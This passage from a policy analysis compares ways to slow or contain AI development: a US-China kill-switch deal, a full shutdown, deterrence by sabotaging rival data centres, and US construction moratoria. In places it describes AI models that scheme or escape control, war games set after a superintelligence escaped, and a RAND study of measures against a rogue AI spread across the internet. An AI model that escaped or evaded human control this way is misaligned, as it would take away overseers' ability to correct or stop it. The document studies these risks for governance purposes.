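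Small violations may be harder to deal with than large ones. One reader of the scenario imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper on a new training method. Academics suspect the method makes models more capable and write to an American agency with 200 employees. The agency is also handling complaints about bias in a European model and the effect of an underwater data centre on fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, two American companies have copied the method. Months later a test suggests that models have become more inclined to scheme, and the president has to decide whether this is worth a crisis. The reader guessed that regulation of this kind might at best halve the speed of AI progress.

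The project replies that even a loose agreement would be safer than none, and that it would welcome a better design for the institution. Kokotajlo's model is the alliance between Washington and Moscow during the Second World War, when officials who distrusted each other planned operations together for years. He pictures hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, rather than a treaty signed by diplomats who then go home. That contact might resolve many disputes before anyone considered using a switch, but the wartime allies had a visible common enemy, and they fell out soon after defeating it.

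### Why China might refuse or cheat

Plan A assumes that Beijing will hide as many chips as it can, so it does not depend on Chinese honesty, but it does require China to sign. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably do not take the risk of losing control of AI seriously and probably believe that time is on their side. He expects them to refuse the deal as long as they hold both views.

They might change their minds if they saw more incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, or if they concluded that American companies were going to reach superintelligence first. A deal would then guarantee China a tie in a race it was losing. Critics are less sure that it is losing. They put the American lead in models at about eight months and note that China is ahead in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. An eight-month gap may not be enough to make a confident rising power accept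 some of the most intrusive inspections in history, even if the gap turns out to be decisive.

Kokotajlo suspects that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal. American officials are more ready than Chinese officials to worry about losing control, but a country in the lead can easily persuade itself to continue. He argues that everyone outside the small group who might end up commanding a superintelligence has reason to prefer Plan A, and that even that group should fear a war with the countries it was leaving behind.

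If Chinese firms have smuggled in chips, the Chinese government may not know where they are. Even if it wanted a deal, it might then be unable to prove that it was complying, and the US government would assume it was cheating. Kokotajlo therefore wants the United States either to enforce its export controls properly or to repeal them.

The project has run about 100 war games on AI crises. In quite a few, players representing the two governments agreed to unplug their data centres, usually after a superintelligent AI had escaped. This is weak evidence about real leaders, but it illustrates why the project wrote the plan before anybody wanted it. Kokotajlo also cites the US government's abrupt order against Anthropic's models in June, which came from an administration that had opposed all AI regulation.

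### Plan S, the full shutdown

The scenario also sketches other strategies, including a global shutdown called Plan S. Its aim is similar to that of MIRI's treaty, and its supporters hope it would provide more than 25 extra years. The AI Futures Project calls it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

The project prefers Plan A largely because it doubts that any pause would last. If a shutdown collapsed after 20 years in which nobody had used capable AI systems to study alignment, the race would resume with the main problem unsolved. Alexander adds that a long delay means going without cures for diseases and leaves humanity exposed to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

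Supporters of a shutdown reply to the first point that governments could go further than MIRI's draft by destroying the chips, factories and lithography machines and dispersing the teams that build them. Recovery might then take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to restore the pause. Supporters also trust governments more to control machines than to control ideas. The crash in share prices would be severe, but Plan A would probably frighten investors too. A slow restart might also go better if the world became more peaceful in the meantime, as Europe has since 1926.

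The two sides disagree most clearly about how much a secret cluster would matter. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be minor under Plan A, where the open programmes would have vastly more chips, but after a shutdown it could be the world's most powerful AI project. If the chips lasted ten years, they could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in that time, some 25 times the computation used for Grok 4. Those who favour a shutdown answer that the chips would wear out, that spies would probably find the site, and that a superintelligence would have trouble seizing power without modern factories and robots, which would be plentiful under Plan A. The project admits that it doesn't know which consideration is stronger.

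MIRI's doubt about using AI systems for safety research also applies to Plan A. If systems capable enough to solve alignment are already untrustworthy, the plan's most valuable years would also be its most dangerous.

### Talks so far

"Pacing the Frontier", the AI employees' letter to which the Institute for Progress responded, appeared in July 2026, the same month as the scenario. It shows that support for having some means of slowing down extends well into the companies, though the signatories did not ask for a particular deal with China. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Such talks might grow into the constant contact that Kokotajlo has in mind, but the agreement does not commit either country to open its data centres to monitoring or declare its chips.

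Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, criticised Plan A for assuming that the United States cannot regulate AI until China agrees to do the same, and Kokotajlo now largely accepts this criticism. Many Americans already want strict rules whatever other countries do, and Chinese developers build on American advances, so slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too. Kokotajlo would have the United States regulate at home first, then ask China to match its rules, and negotiate the full deal if China raced ahead.

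So for now he proposes modest measures, including tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and hiring more AI specialists into government. The boldest would limit how companies use their own data centres. They might have to devote 80% of their computing power to customers, leaving only 20% for research.

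## Deterrence by threatened sabotage of rival data centres

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the United States and China can already sabotage each other's AI projects, and that the threat of this could keep the peace. Unlike the kill switches in Plan A, sabotage would not need the consent of both governments. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

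### From spying to missiles

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states have reason to fear a rival's monopoly on superintelligence. A state that alone had it might quickly invent weapons that neutralised its rivals' nuclear arsenals, and no rival could rely on its promise not to use them. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies too. According to the paper, the most likely route to a monopoly is an "intelligence recursion", fully automated AI research that could set off an intelligence explosion and make a lead of a few months unbeatable. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came close to a monopoly, and the paper argues that no government will attempt one if they all expect this.

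The paper arranges the means of sabotage as a ladder:

1. Spies and hackers find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly degrade its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or drones destroy the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A government that starts at the bottom of the escalation ladder gives its rival several chances to back down. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises countries to build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, to limit deaths if a government reaches the fourth step, physical attack. It also recommends that governments tell one another which projects they would attack, spare data centres that only serve customers, and eventually accept inspections.

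MIRI's draft treaty also permits sabotage and air strikes, but its members would already have agreed on the limits being enforced. In its simplest form, MAIM has no agreed limits and no council to review an attack. One government disables another's project because it considers the project too dangerous, even though the other government has broken no agreement. That makes MAIM closer to the sentence about airstrikes in Yudkowsky's TIME article, though MAIM would let AI progress continue as long as nobody tried to gain dominance.

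Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper never makes clear whether it is predicting this standoff or recommending it. One defender of the paper replied in the comments that it does both. The commenter wrote that states already have the means and motive for sabotage, and that they should keep their projects vulnerable to it even as the technology changes.

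Nuclear missiles deter by threatening retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage under MAIM would come before the rival attacks anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore reject some tests that critics borrow from MAD, such as whether the victim could identify its attacker. This seems fair, since an anonymous saboteur can still stop a project. But the threat can deter only if the rival's project is visible, the forbidden step is clear, the target is vulnerable, there is time to act, and the attacker can bear the victim's response.

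### Seeing the project and drawing the line

Satellites can find a large data centre, but nobody can yet verify from outside what its chips are computing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two errors this could cause. American agencies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing while China took the lead.

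Arnold considers chips and buildings a poor guide to progress, because better algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than its American competitors, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Closer monitoring is also dangerous, because a spy who can tell how near a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods, which gives the rival good reason to treat monitoring as theft.

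Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposals. They expect the threat of sabotage to give governments leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is circular. A government cannot credibly threaten to punish a step it cannot detect, and it cannot detect the step without the inspections the threat is supposed to win. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, such as a rival's ordinary industry, but the rival would see this as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the race would be dangerous without MAIM, but MAIM can hardly make it much safer until governments can see far more of their rivals' AI development than they do now.

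Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at the recursion itself, when thousands of AI systems are doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is the last point at which anyone could react. Developers will also approach the line gradually, handing over a little more of the research each month (strategists call this "salami slicing"), so a rival may never find a moment that justifies an attack.

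Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that require "reasonable" conduct. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, and they would rely on continuing talks to make the line clearer.

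The power grid example offers less support than it seems to, because everyone notices a blackout, whereas a company's AI systems could stop needing human colleagues without anyone outside the company knowing. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor. But enforcing that line would stop much useful AI along with the dangerous kind, and American companies have already gone far past it.

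### Whether sabotage would stop a determined rival

AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a frontier data centre contains billions of dollars' worth of hardware and is too large and hot to bury easily. Most developers have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Stopping a project is harder than damaging it. Engineers watch their training runs closely and save copies as they go, so they could return to an earlier copy after discovering sabotage. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet worm probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. If a similar attack destroyed 11% of the chips in a 60-day training run, the remaining chips could finish it in about 67 days. If it destroyed half, they would need 120 days. A developer that lost a whole campus might rebuild it in as little as four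 months if it could get new chips. In the war games that the MIRI essay draws on, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but did not halt it.

A state will abandon a bid for dominance only if it expects to lose by trying. Let p be the chance that sabotage ends the project, G what the state would gain by succeeding, and L what it would lose if rivals stopped it, both measured against not trying at all. The threat deters if

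p × L > (1 − p) × G, or p > G ÷ (G + L)

If the prize is worth 20 times the possible loss, sabotage must succeed more than 95% of the time to deter a state. In 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, objected that a state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or rivals destroy it. The possible loss from continuing, L, is then little more than wasted money. Even a small chance that the programme will succeed makes it worth continuing, so sabotage would have to be even more reliable to deter it.

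The fifth step of the ladder is meant to raise L by threatening wider losses. MIRI thinks MAIM would not work without such threats, and that they are much more dangerous than sabotage of the project alone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to deter. A state racing for superintelligence would have to spend money on protecting its data centres instead of on research, and it might choose slower and safer methods to avoid an attack. If it refused all talks and kept fortifying its sites, other states would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that threats could slow a race, but it partly gives up the claim that they would keep the peace.

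A government may also have too little time to climb the ladder step by step. If it needed two weeks to try each of the first three steps and assess the results, it would not reach air strikes for six weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would be enough. Their critic David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, thinks it could take only days or weeks. A government that believed him would have to start near the top of the ladder, perhaps on weak evidence. Arnold fears that each side would then try to strike first because it expected the other to.

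### The reply to an attack

Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that the victim can deter the saboteur. The 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be a greater provocation. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also threaten massive retaliation, harden its data centres and hide its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without close coordination.

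Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as officials grasp what superintelligence would mean. They point out that someone in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction (MAD) absurd. In their view, an attempt to gain total power over other states can count as an act of war, which makes sabotage self-defence. A government might come to accept this argument for sabotaging a rival's data centres, but it is much less likely to accept it when its own are sabotaged and it has to decide whether to retaliate.

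Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the AI race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The strategist Thomas Schelling similarly compared a nuclear crisis to two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to light a match on purpose, but each can make an accident more likely. The lower steps of MAIM's ladder would work partly this way, because a rival would fear the sabotage of a training run mainly for what might follow.

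*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda for MIRI, compares a world of mutual sabotage with three other scenarios and rates the dangers of each.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American race for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
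| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher's ratings are judgements, and they give the best ones to the halt that MIRI campaigns for. They expect that, compared with light regulation, threats of sabotage would reduce the danger of losing control, because AI would advance more slowly, but would make war more likely. They call the stability of such a world "ambiguous". Developers would have to protect their models well enough to keep them from terrorists, but not so well that rival governments couldn't monitor and sabotage their work. Barnett and Scher are interested in whether this arrangement could lead to a verified agreement.

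Some researchers at RAND would rather make AI projects hard to disrupt. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry resilient. Their model is the Cold War, when measures that helped missile forces survive a first strike stabilised the nuclear rivalry by reducing the incentive to attempt one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

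The advice to fortify data centres conflicts with MAIM's advice, because Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see a heavily fortified data centre as an escalation. The better choice depends on how large an advantage the first superintelligence would give its owner. Fortification would make the race less tense if other states could catch up or defend themselves, but if the first to succeed would rule the rest, a rival might attack before the fortifications were finished.

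### What strikes on nuclear sites achieved

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The reactor was not yet operating, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on new Iraqi sources, found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid prompted a weapons programme, hidden from inspectors, that had not existed before. The raid made Iraq more determined to build a bomb but forced it to take a slower technical route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build one.

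The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a leaked early assessment that the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. The Pentagon later put the delay at one to two years. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

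The strikes on Iraq and Iran delayed their nuclear programmes but made them harder to monitor, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on monitoring more than almost anything else. An AI developer would lose less knowledge in a strike than a nuclear programme, because it can keep copies of its models and code elsewhere. But it would also need new chips, which are much harder to replace in secret. The delay might therefore be longer for China, which already struggles to buy the best chips, than for the United States. A larger difference is that China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq and Iran could not do.

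### Whether a strike would be lawful

The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. They usually require that the need for self-defence be instant and overwhelming, and leave no choice of means. This test comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Far fewer lawyers accept preventive force against a danger that may arise later.

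The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the Osirak raid as a clear violation of the Charter. It adopted no such resolution on the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and the United States could have vetoed one. The United States said it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Many international lawyers disagreed, because they saw no evidence that Iran was about to attack with a nuclear weapon.

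Training a model is further from an armed attack than building a bomb is. A missile strike on a data centre in peacetime would therefore probably be illegal, unless the attacker could show that the project was about to be used against it. Announcing the policy might be illegal too, since the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that states may not threaten force they could not lawfully use. The law is less clear on the mildest measures. International law has no general ban on spying, and lawyers disagree about how it treats covert hacking that destroys nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a bid for superintelligence can be an act of war reads better as a proposal to change the law than as a description of it.

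### Drones over Amazon's data centres

Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with it and killed its supreme leader. Amazon said that drones directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone damaged a site in Bahrain by landing nearby, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's cloud. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

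Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, and Kahn (2026) reports outages in banking and payments. The strikes damaged the buildings as well as the power supply, and Amazon expected the repairs to take a long time, according to Reuters reporting in Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*.

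The attacks confirm that a middling military power can disable large data centres with drones. They are weaker evidence about deterrence. Iran was already at war, so they do not show how a nuclear power at peace would respond to a similar strike, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop a dangerous AI project. Following the advice to build away from cities would protect people from explosions, but the banks' customers would have lost service wherever the buildings stood. A strike on a site that both trains models and serves customers would disrupt service in a similar way.

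### If the AI has already escaped

Bombing a data centre would not help much if a dangerous AI had already copied itself to computers around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a preliminary study for RAND, examined three extreme measures that a government might take alone and at short notice:

- detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics;
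- shutting down the global internet;
- releasing a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one.

Vermeer examined three ways to stop an out-of-control AI: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and a second AI sent to hunt the first. He found that none could be relied on to work and that all risked serious collateral damage. The pulse from an American nuclear test in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 km away. A pulse strong enough to destroy an AI's computers would also destroy much of the power grid, which hospitals and water supplies depend on. The internet would be hard to shut down because it is made up of thousands of separate networks, and closing it would stop payments and cut off the people fighting the AI from one another. The hunting AI might also get out of control.

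A government would also have to work out what was attacking it. *Infinite Potential* describes a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was responsible emerged as a key need, because the international response depended on it. This would be harder under MAIM, since governments would already be sabotaging one another in secret and might easily mistake a rogue AI's attack for a rival's.

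## Bans on building data centres in the United States

A government can limit the number of data centres at home by refusing them permits or electricity, without a treaty or a threat of sabotage. In 2026 New York and Texas each did a version of this, voters in about 40 American communities approved local limits, and members of Congress proposed a bill to stop construction nationwide. The bill cites the danger that AI will wipe out humanity, but the states and communities acted mostly for other reasons, such as the cost of electricity.

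### The Moratorium Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) on 25 March 2026. His office's press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presented it as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. The bill's findings quote AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who sees a 10% to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". They also cite Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei as willing to slow down. Both men said they would do so only if other countries slowed down too, but the bill does not include that condition.

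A site would count as an AI data centre if it met either of two tests:

- it trains or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its size;
- it can draw more than 20 MW, and has either racks that take at least 20 kilowatts each or liquid cooling for individual components.

A 10 MW site could therefore fall under the freeze if it ran AI models at scale, a phrase the bill leaves undefined. The second test might also cover a large supercomputer used only for physics.

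From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building such a site, or upgrade an existing one. Work would stop on half-finished campuses such as Microsoft's in Wisconsin. Finished data centres could keep running, and their owners could train models of any size in them. The bill doesn't say whether replacing old chips with new ones counts as upgrading. If replacement were allowed, owners could multiply the computing power in their existing buildings; otherwise the sites would slowly become outdated.

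The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The department would publish quarterly reports on each site's finances, energy, water, emissions, noise, wages and jobs, but the reports would not have to cover what the chips compute.

The freeze has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and did three things:

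1. required the federal government to approve AI products as safe and effective before release;
2. ensured that workers share the gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses and to spread the companies' wealth;
3. ensured that new AI data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, that they create union jobs, and that affected communities can reject them.

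The first condition amounts to licensing AI models. The other two go far beyond AI safety, and it is hard to see how any law could ensure that a gigawatt of new demand never raised anyone's electricity bill. Congress could still end the freeze on easier terms by passing another ordinary law.

The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres in any country without comparable laws. This is a cruder version of Belfield's chip agreement, which would reward any country that regulated large training runs. Probably no country has laws on AI approval, shared wealth and union labour that would qualify, so the ban would at first cover allies as well as China. Together with the freeze at home, it would leave Nvidia with almost no lawful market for new AI chips. The ban's effect would depend largely on whether the Commerce Department applied it to chips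 shipped directly from Taiwanese factories to foreign buyers, as the department already does with some controls on China.

Few members of Congress have signed up. LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026), a tracking page, listed no cosponsors in the Senate. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' version (2026), H.R. 9442, in June with nine cosponsors. By the end of August she had 14, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Both bills went to committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. (For a bill aimed at the models themselves, and the effect of the midterm elections on it, see "The bill to pause large models and ban superintelligence".)

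### New York and Texas

New York became the first state with a moratorium on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. According to *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the order stops the state's environmental department from issuing certain permits until officials have studied how data centres affect the grid, water, air and neighbours. It sets no deadline for the study. Projects that need only local approval can go ahead, and so can sites used mainly for research, an exemption that an AI developer might try to claim for a training cluster. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) described the order more broadly, as a one-year halt to the construction of data centres that use 50 MW or more.

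New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, with a 20 MW threshold, according to the National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*. In *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, lawyers at Hodgson Russ expected Hochul to veto the bill by the end of the year. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a similar freeze in the spring because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill, according to The News Minute's *New York imposes a one year data center moratorium as concerns grow*.

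On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the state's main grid. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) put all connection requests at 474 gigawatts, about 90% of them from data centres. The total is more than five times the grid's record demand. ERCOT, the grid operator, stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 MW or more, and in September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits as well.

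The agency resumed permits on 16 November. Some reports took this as the end of the freeze, but as of 28 November the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* had found no sign that ERCOT had resumed connections. ERCOT's audit reports were due on 10 December. The pause holds up far less than 474 gigawatts of construction, because many of the requests are speculative. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts of demand, from the first group it would study.

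Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. She takes office on 19 January.

### Counting the ballot measures

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters declined to require extra review of large industrial projects. The National Law Review's count is the best available because it covers a single day and every measure in it has a result.

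Other totals cover different times or sets of measures, but all show the restrictions winning almost everywhere. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counts 33 out of 45 as passed, but that figure dates from early the next morning, when six more were ahead and five places had reported nothing. The figure of 46 out of 47 is a Ballotpedia tally of measures on ballots throughout 2026, as Chen (2026) reports in *Election results 2026*. Trackers also disagree about which measures concern data centres, so their totals differ even for the same day.

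Many of the measures only cap a site's power, typically at 25 MW, or pause approvals for a period such as 180 days. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) wrongly reported that every place except Harwood had banned construction or halted all planned sites. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counted at least six outright bans, despite its title. Two were in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, where about three quarters of voters supported them. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

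Most projects that already have permits will probably go ahead. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) predicts this for Ohio, which had the most ballot measures and has more than 200 projects planned or under construction. Earlier bans had little effect. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027.

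### Bills, water and noise

Ohio voters told WVXU that they feared higher electricity bills and objected to noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy about projects. An organiser in northern Florida told Capital B that people on their doorsteps almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Capital B also traces the opposition to protests against xAI's site in Memphis and describes it as part of an older fight against placing polluting industry near Black neighbourhoods. Hochul and Abbott cited similar concerns about the grid, water and neighbours as reasons for their pauses. Loss of control over AI hardly comes up in these accounts.

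Most of the polling was also about local development. A Heatmap survey in August found that 75% of Americans opposed data centre development in their community, The New Republic reports. A Pew survey found that six in ten would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). In Ohio, 55% opposed construction in their communities and 57% supported legal restrictions and power caps. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that only one in three Americans approved of the pace of building.

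In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The figure combines the two subjects and doesn't show which worry, if any, decided a vote.

Supporters of construction point to jobs and tax revenue. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation puts investment in the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030. The number of permanent jobs is disputed. Oracle's representatives promised 1,000 at the campus in Abilene, Texas, while the Texas Tribune reported that running it would take about 100 people (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Even with 100 jobs, Abilene expects about $30 million a year from the project.

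A coalition formed over electricity bills and water use may not stay together to support AI safety measures. A company can address most of these complaints by paying for its own power plant, recycling its water and building far from houses, and still train any model it likes.

### What a site below the limit could train

Suppose that each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, and runs at 40% of its peak. A 20 MW site could then power

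20,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 14,300 chips

Together they would perform about 5.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold, in about three weeks. The same sum for the other limits gives:

| Limit on a site's power | H100s at the limit | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW (second test in the federal bill) | 14,300 | 20 days | 203 days |
| 25 MW (many local measures) | 17,900 | 16 days | 162 days |
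| 50 MW (New York) | 35,700 | 8 days | 81 days |
| 75 MW (Texas grid pause) | 53,600 | 5 days | 54 days |

The federal bill's "at scale" test would probably block new training sites of all these sizes. The state and local rules in the table would allow sites just below their limits. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW because their largest projects face delays. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a fixed limit in megawatts allows larger training runs every year.

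Existing sites matter more. Colossus 2 alone has more than a million H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of peak performance, a million of these could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, about 25 times the computation used to train Grok 4. Even if a ban stopped construction tomorrow, American companies could still train models much larger than any whose size is publicly known.

The freeze would stop data centres from growing. Without it, the power capacity of the largest site would rise 64-fold in five years if it kept doubling every ten months, as it has recently. Under a freeze, developers would have to divide the chips they already had between customers and research. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, two years of progress would be worth about as much as a cluster nine times the size, though progress might be slower without ever larger clusters for experiments. A freeze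 could therefore delay dangerous systems, perhaps by years, but it could not prevent anyone from building them.

### A brake, a bargaining tool or unilateral disarmament

People who fear superintelligence disagree about whether that delay is worthwhile. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, opposes construction bans in the United States. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour give two reasons on its behalf.

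The first is that a construction ban would not stop companies such as OpenAI and Meta from pursuing superintelligence, because data centres are only one means to it. If they could not build more, they would put the money into better algorithms and run the results on the sites they have. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, originally cost about $43,000 and that training an equivalent costs $73 today. Some of that saving must come from better chips, which a ban would hold back, so the example overstates what research alone can do, but the arithmetic for Colossus 2 still supports their argument.

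Their second reason is that the ban would be "unilateral disarmament". They distinguish superintelligence from its precursors, such as chips and today's models, which armies and laboratories already use. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, since an uncontrollable system threatens its owner too. But they think a country that gave up the precursors on its own would be weaker and would depend on its rivals' goodwill. They want agreements on data centres that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

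The case for a freeze is easier to make if the aim is only to slow AI development. Nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous system would require. If it is more than today's sites can supply, stopping their growth would allow more time for safety research, talks and the development of verification equipment. A freeze is also easy to check because inspectors can see a building site, while they can't yet reliably tell what chips are computing. Congress would not have to decide which models are dangerous.

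The Moratorium Act is also designed as a bargaining tool. AI companies could not expand until Congress passed a law on approving their products, which would give them a reason to want that law quickly. The export ban would put similar pressure on foreign governments that want American chips. This seems sound in principle, but the bill contains so many other demands that the pressure could easily produce the wrong bargain. Companies might offer lower utility bills and union jobs, which voters have asked for, and Congress might lift the freeze in return without passing any law on dangerous models.

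Kokotajlo argues that the United States should regulate at home before it asks China to do the same, without waiting for a treaty, whereas ControlAI prefers conditional agreements. But the measures Kokotajlo proposes govern how data centres are used, and he has not used this argument to call for stopping their construction.

### Whether building would move elsewhere

Companies and their trade groups warn that banned data centres will be built elsewhere. The data centre operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment out of the state. Higgins, in *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*, quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who fears that companies will build overseas, and a climate-risk executive who expects them to choose more permissive states.

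These predictions come from people with an interest or a position in the dispute, and New York is a poor test of them because it had attracted few of the largest sites before the order. Companies are still very likely to move projects between states, since they already choose among states by the price of land and power, but a national freeze would remove that option.

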